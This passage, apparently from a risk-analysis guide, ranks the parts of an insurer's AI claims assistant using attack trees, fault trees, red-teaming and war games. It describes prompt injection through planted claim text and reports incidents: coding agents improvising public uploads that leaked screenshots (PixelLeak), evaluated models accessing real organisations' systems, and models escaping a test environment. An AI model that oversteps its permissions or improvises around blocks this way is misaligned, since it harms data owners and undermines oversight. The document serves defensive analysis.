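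Another rule can make a system look safer when analysts find new weaknesses. Nagaraja and Bahsi give an attack step the complexity shared by most of the ways in, and treat a tie as "high". In their example, four of the five ways in have low complexity. If an analyst found three more, all with high complexity, there would be four of each. The injection would then be rated high complexity and the path's score would fall from 3.89 to 2.22, although the attacker would still have all the original options. They describe the treatment of ties as conservative, but it lowers the estimated risk.

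The trees are more useful than the scores. They show that prompt injection and weak authentication can each lead to all three of the goals the researchers studied. Many separate paths to harm pass through choke points like these, so one good defence there can protect against several attacks. The method also works on a system that hasn't been built yet. But the hospital assistant is a modelled case, and the researchers didn't compare their scores with real attacks.

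### What a fault tree adds

A fault tree has the same AND and OR structure, but the analyst assigns a probability to each event. Two obstacles in a row then reduce the risk more than one does, unlike when only the lowest score counts. The analyst can also include honest mistakes and rate an approval step by how much it catches.

Suppose the insurer looks at claims from clinics it has never dealt with before. A wrongful payment on such a claim needs three things (all figures are invented):

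- The claim contains planted text (probability 0.02) OR the clerk makes an error, such as attaching the wrong invoice (0.01).
- AND the model acts on it by requesting a payment (0.3).
- AND the approval step misses it (0.8, since reviewers catch 20%).

The chance that at least one of the first two events happens is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.0298. Multiplying by 0.3 and 0.8 gives 0.00715, or about 7 wrongful payments in 1,000 such claims.

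Importance measures quantify how much each event matters to the total risk. **Birnbaum importance** is the risk if the event were certain minus the risk if it were impossible. The risk would be 0.24 if planted text were certain and 0.0024 if it were impossible, so its Birnbaum importance is 0.238. **Fussell-Vesely importance** is the share of the total risk that involves the event. Planted text is involved in 0.0048 of the total risk of 0.00715, or 67%.

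| Event | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Change | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | 0.02 | 0.238 | 0.67 | Halved | 0.0048 |
| Clerk error | 0.01 | 0.235 | 0.34 | Halved | 0.0060 |
| Model acts on it | 0.3 | 0.024 | 1.0 | Halved | 0.0036 |
| Approval misses it | 0.8 | 0.009 | 1.0 | Cut to 0.2 | 0.0018 |

The two measures give nearly opposite orders. By Birnbaum importance, planted text comes first and approval last. By Fussell-Vesely importance, the model and approval share first place, because no wrongful payment can happen without them. (The shares add up to more than 1 because several events contribute to the same payment.)

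Neither ranking is enough to decide what the insurer should do. Approval has the lowest Birnbaum importance but offers the largest improvement. Raising the reviewers' catch rate from 20% to 80% cuts the risk to 0.0018, a much larger reduction than halving the amount of planted text would give. Removing all planted text would still leave a risk of 0.0024.

The reason is that Birnbaum importance measures the effect of a change of a given size, but not how large a change is possible. In a tree like this one, multiplying the two gives the reduction in risk:

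reduction in risk = Birnbaum importance × change in probability

This is about 0.0054 for approval (0.009 × 0.6) and about 0.0024 for planted text (0.238 × 0.01). Planted text is already rare, so there is little left to remove, while the approval step currently fails four times out of five.

This conclusion assumes that reviewers can reach a catch rate of 80%, and the experiments on approval give reasons to doubt that. If better prompts and shorter lists raised the rate only to 40%, the risk would be 0.0054, and halving planted text would be the better choice. The two options result in equal risk at a catch rate of about 47%. So the insurer should find out what catch rate its reviewers can reach before it spends money on them.

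#### When failures go together

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the events are independent, but in the claims assistant they often aren't. A forged invoice good enough to mislead the model may well mislead the reviewer too.

If reviewers score 80% on planted text, but each clerk approves her own claims and never catches her own errors, the risk is about 0.0042 instead of 0.0018. Having a second person approve each payment would remove most of that difference with little extra effort.

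A shared cause can matter even more. Suppose the model and the reviewer's screen both take the yearly limit from the same spreadsheet, and the probability that the limit is wrong in a way that causes a wrongful payment is 0.002. The model and the reviewer would then fail together. This event, which was missing from the original tree, raises the risk from 0.0018 to about 0.0038, more than any other remaining cause adds. The analyst should therefore check, for every AND in the tree, whether a single event could cause both failures, and add any such event separately.

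The probabilities are mostly guesses, but some results hold even if the guesses are wrong, because they follow from the structure of the fault tree. For example, the model and the approval step have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1.0 whatever the probabilities are, as long as no payment can bypass them. Such results are more trustworthy than a difference between 0.238 and 0.235.

A fault tree also covers only one kind of loss. The top event here is a wrongful payment of any amount. Leaked medical files would need a separate tree, and its probabilities couldn't be compared directly with these. The insurer can use the importance measures to rank events within a tree, but not to decide whether to worry more about payments or medical files.

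### Which criterion comes first

The insurer can combine the useful parts of these methods in three steps:

1. **Worst credible loss.** Put the parts into a few broad groups by the size of this loss.
2. **Achievable reduction.** Within each group, put first the parts where a realistic change would prevent the most harm.
3. **Choke points.** Where two parts are still about equal, choose the one that more paths to harm pass through.

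The ranking starts with loss because loss is usually easier to estimate than probability. The insurer knows how many answers its log contains, but it can't reliably estimate how likely a thief is to copy them. A method that multiplies loss by probability can rank a disastrous failure low because of a guess about its probability.

The worst credible loss counts all the harm that occurs until someone stops it, so it includes frequent small harms, which may add up to more than a rare large one. A comment on Wheeler's article describes a company that puts all its effort into work at 1,000 feet, where it has few accidents, while 60 people a month have incidents at 10 feet. Ranking by the worst single accident would put the work at 1,000 feet first, but 60 incidents a month, continuing indefinitely, would also be a large loss.

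A loss should count as credible only if the analyst can describe how a few failures could lead to it. The groups also have to be broad, or the insurer will again have to decide between scores of 811 and 799.

### The five parts in order

This ranking assumes the original set-up: no daily payment limit, an approval step that catches 20%, 90 days of full logs and corrections that nobody reviews. All figures are invented. Clerks accept 70% of wrong answers, as before, and the assistant recommends 200 refusals a day, of which 2% are wrong.

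| Rank | Part | Worst credible loss | What a realistic change achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieval | 28 wrongful refusals a day from one false notice, or files shown to clerks with no right to them | Prevents almost all of both |
| 2 | Interface | About 3 wrongful refusals a day, which may go unnoticed for months | Cuts them by 80% |
| 3 | Log store | 180,000 answers stolen | Cuts the number by 72% |
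| 4 | Tuning pipeline | 28 wrongful refusals a day until the insurer restores an older model | Unknown |
| 5 | Payment tool | €360,000 in six hours | Cuts the loss to €50,000 a day |

The first four parts belong in one group because they can harm many people in ways that money can't put right. The payment tool belongs in a lower group because the losses it can cause, though large, are financial. The insurer may recover some of them, and clerks can pay urgent claims by hand if the tool stops.

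**Retrieval** comes first because two fixed rules can remove most of the danger: coverage answers must draw on a controlled collection, and an access filter must run before the search. Controls on retrieval also protect later steps, because its results go into answers, payment requests and logs, and can influence the corrections clerks make.

**The interface** causes fewer wrongful refusals a day, but they add up to 84 in 30 days, perhaps unnoticed. A second clerk could work out the coverage for every recommended refusal from the products team's own copy of the policy, without seeing the assistant's answer. Checking 200 refusals a day at four minutes each would take about 13 hours, or two minutes for each of the 400 clerks. If the second clerk catches 80% of the wrongful refusals, they fall from 2.8 a day to about 0.6.

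The same check would catch wrongful refusals that began in the index or the tuned model, since they all appear on the same screen. The interface therefore ranks above **the log store**, where the possible reduction is similar. Deleting most answers after 14 days would leave 50,800 to steal, but it wouldn't make any other part safer.

**The tuning pipeline** could do as much damage as a false notice, and for longer. It ranks fourth only because nobody knows how much reviewing corrections would help, since a poisoned correction can look harmless. The low rank doesn't mean the pipeline is safe, so the insurer should rely more on limits outside the model until it has a better remedy.

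**The payment tool** ranks last, which may surprise people who think of it as the dangerous part. The insurer should still set the daily limit straight away, because this takes little effort and the ranking is mainly for deciding where to spend scarce time on analysis and testing.

#### What would change the order

Each place in the ranking depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

| If this turns out to be true | The order changes like this |
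|---|---|
| The bank's credential allows payments of €50,000, and the harness fails to enforce the €2,000 limit | The payment tool could lose €9 million in six hours and moves to the top group, perhaps to first place |
| Clerks can't pay urgent claims by hand | The payment tool can delay treatment and joins the top group |
| The second clerk catches fewer than about 72% of wrongful refusals | The log store moves ahead of the interface |
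| The log contains working passwords to the claims files | The log store may move to first place, because a thief could reach far more than 180,000 answers |
| Coverage answers already come from a controlled collection, and the filter works | Retrieval drops below the interface |
| Reviewing corrections turns out to catch nearly all bad examples | The tuning pipeline moves up, because the insurer can now do something about it |

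The second clerk's estimated catch rate of 80% is the least well supported figure in the ranking, because it is higher than reviewers achieved in any of the approval experiments. People may be more careful when working out the coverage from scratch than when approving a request, but the insurer has no evidence of that yet. Until it does, the components ranked second and third are nearly tied.

The order also depends on a value judgement, which can't be calculated. It treats a patient giving up treatment and a stranger reading a diagnosis as comparable harms, and both as worse than losing money. An insurer close to bankruptcy might reasonably rank the payment tool higher, since it can't settle anyone's claims without money. The people responsible for the losses should make this judgement and write it beside the ranking so that others can disagree with it.

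## Testing the ranking and knowing when to redo it

The assumptions behind the insurer's ranking are predictions, so the insurer can test them. It should write down each prediction before testing it, along with the result that would change the ranking. Otherwise people may decide afterwards that they expected whatever happened.

| Prediction (invented figures) | Test | Result that would change the ranking |
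|---|---|---|
| One false notice causes 28 wrongful refusals a day | Add a false notice to a test copy and ask 40 questions it should affect | Few answers repeat the notice |
| No payment can exceed €2,000 | Switch off the harness's check and request €50,000 through the bank's test service | The payment goes through |
| Clerks can pay urgent claims by hand | Switch off the payment tool for a morning | Urgent claims pile up |
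| A second clerk catches 80% of wrongful refusals | Plant wrong refusals among practice claims | Second clerks catch fewer than about 72% |
| The log contains no working passwords | Search the log for passwords and check whether they still work | One does |

The fourth test needs more than the 50 planted cases that gave a rough catch rate for reviewers. If second clerks catch 40 of 50, their true catch rate could still be below 72%. If they catch 120 of 150, that rate is probably between 73% and 86%.

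### Breaking one part at a time

The test copy is a duplicate of the assistant with invented claimants, a simulated bank and a mail server that delivers nothing. An engineer disables or corrupts one part, runs a fixed set of requests, and records what reaches the clerk's screen, the bank, the outgoing mail, the log and the model provider. The engineer then restores that part and moves on to the next.

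Disabling and corrupting the same part can have different effects. If the engineer switches off the staff directory, the access filter can't look up a clerk's department, so it might block every document or leak them all. If the directory instead lists the clerk under the wrong department, the filter works normally but returns the wrong files, with no error message.

Tests should measure what leaves the system at every exit. In an invented example, with the filter off, 90 of 100 test searches put forbidden passages into the model's input, and 20 of the answers repeat them. Someone who read only the answers would count 20 leaks, but the passages from all 90 searches also went to the log and the model provider.

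Some harm occurs only when two parts fail, and a system with 20 parts has 190 possible pairs. The insurer can limit itself to pairs that a fault tree joins with an AND gate and pairs that a single cause could break together.

### False records that show where data goes

The engineer can also invent claimants, give each a diagnosis containing a unique phrase, and put each record in only one store, such as the fraud team's files, the log or the month's corrections. If one of the phrases later appears in an outside company's support ticket, the engineer knows which store it came from. The Dragos experiment traced leaks from AI providers in a similar way.

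False records can stay in the live system after release so that testing continues. The insurer has to keep a list of them somewhere the assistant can't search, or a clerk may try to settle a claim for someone who doesn't exist. If a planted phrase never turns up, that is only weak evidence of safety, like an unused key in the Dragos experiment.

### Rehearsing an incident

The estimate of €360,000 for the payment tool's worst credible loss depends on someone stopping it within six hours. A rehearsal can test whether staff would manage that. In the rehearsal, a manager announces that the assistant is paying the wrong people, and staff have to stop it, cancel its credential, suspend the deletion of logs and pay urgent claims by hand. The tool normally pays about 12 claims an hour, so if clerks manage only 5, about 21 claims will be waiting after three hours (invented figures). If some of those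 are for operations, the tool belongs in the top group.

To measure how long people take to notice a problem, the insurer could have the tool make a few small wrong payments to an account the insurer owns. The insurer would tell only the person running the exercise, because an announced rehearsal can't measure this.

### Attacking the system instead of the model

Organisations often test AI by red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, criticises how this works for generative AI. It draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red-teaming and 69 about cybersecurity red-teaming. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none described planning the exercise, scanning the system for weaknesses or attacking its ordinary software.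 None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component.

The other criticism is that AI red-teaming has little connection to real harm. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) attributes this to a tendency to make attacks efficient without considering their consequences. At the insurer, a red team could spend a month getting the model to write insults and report a 60% success rate without finding out whether a claimant's letter can trigger a payment.

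The review counted published papers, and companies' private tests may be broader. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) also recommends testing the whole system as well as the model. Sinha and colleagues add that the right controls can make a secure system out of insecure components, so testing the model alone can't establish where it belongs in a ranking.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that red-teaming, however broad, can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. If a red team fails to get a payment out of the assistant, that justifies some confidence, but not removing the daily limit.

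### A war game between two teams

In March 2026, Walsh and colleagues presented a war game that links attacks to losses. The imagined system was a swarm of drones guarding a base's perimeter, with an AI agent that let one person supervise all of them. The defenders used the security variant of STPA to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The attackers used a modified version and knew only part of the design.

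To make up for this, the attackers listed the jobs that any such system must do: plan a route, avoid obstacles, turn the plan into actions, keep the drone stable, and recognise things worth reporting. All five existed in the defenders' design. The attackers then looked for ways to make each job go wrong. Three of their attacks aimed to stop the drone from raising an alert about an intruder:

- Disguising intruders as friendly troops failed, because the defenders had planned to identify their own people with tags.
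- Wearing printed patterns that confuse image recognition had no clear outcome without a practical test.
- Creating ambiguous signals to lure the drone off its route succeeded, because the defenders had no protection against it.

Of the attackers' 21 ideas, 20 were relevant to the system and the defenders had not anticipated 11. Three succeeded and seven partly succeeded. This was one exercise on an imagined system, and the teams seem to have judged most outcomes on paper, so the figures don't show how much other defenders would miss. The exercise was more useful for finding particular gaps and deciding which protections needed a real test.

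Both teams named the same four losses, but in different orders. The defenders listed loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the attackers listed information first and life third. Similarly, a fraudster would probably put first the payment tool, which the insurer put last. The insurer's order can still be right, because it reflects how much harm each part could do, but it doesn't predict where attackers will try hardest.

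To run its own war game, the insurer could have one team complete its map and ranking without showing them to a second team. The second team would know only what an outsider could find out, for example that an assistant reads letters and pays claims. It would draw its own map, rank the parts and plan attacks. The teams would then compare their work and use the test copy to try any attacks whose outcome was still undecided.

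Two independent lists also give a rough estimate of how many parts both teams missed. Suppose the first team lists 18 parts, the second lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists (invented figures). The second team found two-thirds of the first team's parts. If it also found two-thirds of all the safety-critical parts, the total is 15 ÷ (2/3), or between 22 and 23. The two lists together contain 21, so one or two parts are probably missing. The true number could be higher, because a part that is hard for one team to notice is often hard for the other too.

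### Six hazard scenarios for a retrieval assistant

A team can adapt an existing list of scenarios instead of writing its own. Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, used STPA to derive six scenarios for assistants that search documents. They work at MITRE, a US research organisation, and did the analysis for the Department of Defense. Their example is a fictional assistant that helps intelligence analysts find patterns and answer questions from their leaders.

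| Scenario | Technical risk | Severity for the mission | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user gets the system to produce malicious content | High | Moderate | Red-teaming, model benchmarks |
| A user puts the system to unauthorised use | Low | Moderate | Red-teaming |
| A harmless request produces unacceptable content | Low | Low | Red-teaming, model benchmarks |
| Nobody notices a poor answer | High | High | User tests, answer quality, retrieval quality, model benchmarks |
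| The user can't correct a poor answer | Low | High | User tests of corrections and fallbacks |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | User tests |

AI experts rate the technical risk, then users and mission experts rate the severity. Only the scenario in which a poor answer goes unnoticed is rated high on both, so it would be tested first. A benchmark score for the model covers only a small part of that scenario, because the search may have supplied the wrong documents or the analyst may not have looked closely. Half of the scenarios need tests with users.

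The method also includes tests for different levels of access. Testers who can't inspect the model or the search can still give the finished system to users and see whether the users catch its mistakes.

The ratings only illustrate the method, since the assistant is fictional and Charnetzki and Pomales report no test results. In their model of the system, a person takes every action after reading an answer, so the list has no scenario for a payment that nobody approved or a thief who copies the logs. The insurer would have to add both.

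### When the map is wrong

All these methods can miss a part that appears after the analysis. This happened in PixelLeak, a series of leaks that came to light in September 2026. Developers had asked AI coding agents to change how a program looked and to show reviewers screenshots from before and after. The code was in private GitHub repositories. People could attach images through a web browser, but the command-line software that agents use had no such function, so some agents created public repositories and put the screenshots there.

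Glow's original report, *PixelLeak*, counts over 13,000 internal images in more than 900 repositories. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* reports 343 affected organisations. The images included a utility company's billing records and a financial firm's screen for withdrawing a named client's money.

A map of the original system would have shown the private repository and the agent's access to it, but not the public repository that exposed the images, because that didn't exist yet. In 93% of cases, the public repository was under an employee's own username, so a company that checked only its own GitHub account would have missed it. A list of the agent's capabilities could still have revealed the danger, because its credentials allowed it to publish.

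The workaround also spread much too quickly for an annual review to catch it in time. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved it within a week as a "skill", a set of reusable instructions, and went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

GitHub added a command-line option for attachments on 1 September, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026). This removes the original reason for the workaround, but agents may improvise again when something else blocks them. Mynavi News also reports that Glow hasn't explained how it found and counted the images or said whether outsiders took any. Glow is a security vendor, so it benefits from concern about such leaks. Its reproduction of the behaviour in its own lab is good evidence for the mechanism but not for the totals.

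A safeguard can also create an unmapped part. When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, Claude Code saves the command, including any password in it, to a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, a security company, found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files. An analyst who had recorded the approval step only as a protection would have missed the passwords it was saving.

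A map can also include every part and still be wrong about a boundary. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests run in environments built by an outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments connected. In three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July.

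Anthropic thinks checking every access path beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The insurer's test copy needs the same precaution. Before breaking anything in it, an engineer should try to reach the real bank, the real mail server and an outside website from inside the copy, and confirm that every attempt fails.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In a later assessment, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. If the model contributed, closing the connection isn't enough, and the model may need a higher rank as well. An organisation should therefore keep its ranking open to revision until the investigation ends.

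### Changes that should reopen the analysis

The insurer can decide in advance which changes require new work.

| Change | Example (invented) | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The assistant can book medical assessments | Look for unsafe commands and dangerous combinations with existing tools |
| A wider credential | The payment limit rises from €2,000 to €5,000 | Recalculate the worst credible loss, which rises from €360,000 to €900,000 without a daily limit |
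| A new document source | Clinics can upload reports directly | Find out who can change the reports, and test them with planted text |
| A model replacement | The provider retires the old model | Measure errors, safeguards and clerks' acceptance of wrong answers again |
| A new provider | Requests now pass through a router | Trace the copies with false records |
| Longer retention | The log keeps refusals for a year instead of 90 days | Recount the answers a thief could take, which rise from 50,800 to 105,800 |
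| A near miss | A clerk happens to stop a payment to a fraudster's account | Find out why it got that far and whether the ranking allowed for it |

Most of these changes affect only a few parts, so the insurer doesn't have to repeat the whole analysis each time. But it should compare the current system with the version it last analyzed in full, not with the version before the latest change. Five 10% increases in a payment limit may each look too small to matter, but together they raise it by 61%.

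A near miss is an event that could have caused a loss but didn't, so it provides evidence about the ranking without the harm. Another organisation's incident can serve the same purpose. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment. An insurer whose developers use coding agents could treat PixelLeak as a reason to search for its own screenshots. Glow recommends including former employees' accounts in the search and not relying on scanners that read only text.

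Some changes happen without a decision by anyone at the insurer, such as when a provider updates its model or an agent finds a workaround. To detect these changes, software could check every week whether the credentials in use and the addresses receiving data still match the map. It could also ask the model a fixed set of questions to see whether its answers have changed. A full review once a year would catch some of the changes these checks miss.

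### Who decides, and what an outsider can check

The ranking needs one owner who is accountable for the losses and has the power to stop the system. At the insurer, this could be the head of claims. Engineers can estimate how often a part fails, but they are poorly placed to judge how a delayed operation would affect a patient. The owner also needs the authority to narrow what the assistant may do. The analysis of published safety frameworks found that nobody clearly had this authority.

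Individual users shouldn't make these decisions for the whole organisation. Glow's researchers argue that the configuration of coding agents "belongs with your security team rather than with each developer" (Help Net Security, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, 2026). The insurer can't leave these decisions to a supplier either. Although a partner had built Anthropic's test environments, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

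The head of claims probably has speed targets, which creates a conflict of interest. Someone else should therefore choose the testers and receive their results, and the privacy officer should be able to pause a release.

For an outsider to check the decision, the insurer has to keep the dated map, the losses, the ranking with its reasons, and every prediction with its test and raw results, including the failures. It also has to record the versions of the model, software and documents, so that someone else can repeat the test. An entry might look like this (invented):

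| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction, 2 March | Second clerks catch 80% of wrongful refusals, and below 72% the log store moves ahead of the interface |
| Result, 20 March | They caught 96 of 150, or 64% |
| Decision, 23 March | The head of claims moves the log store to second place |
| Disagreement | The privacy officer wanted to stop the assistant recommending refusals until a new test |
| Reopen if | The model, the policy terms or the checking screen changes |

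The outsider also needs access to material that the organisation didn't select. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Under the agreement, which initially runs for eight weeks, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.
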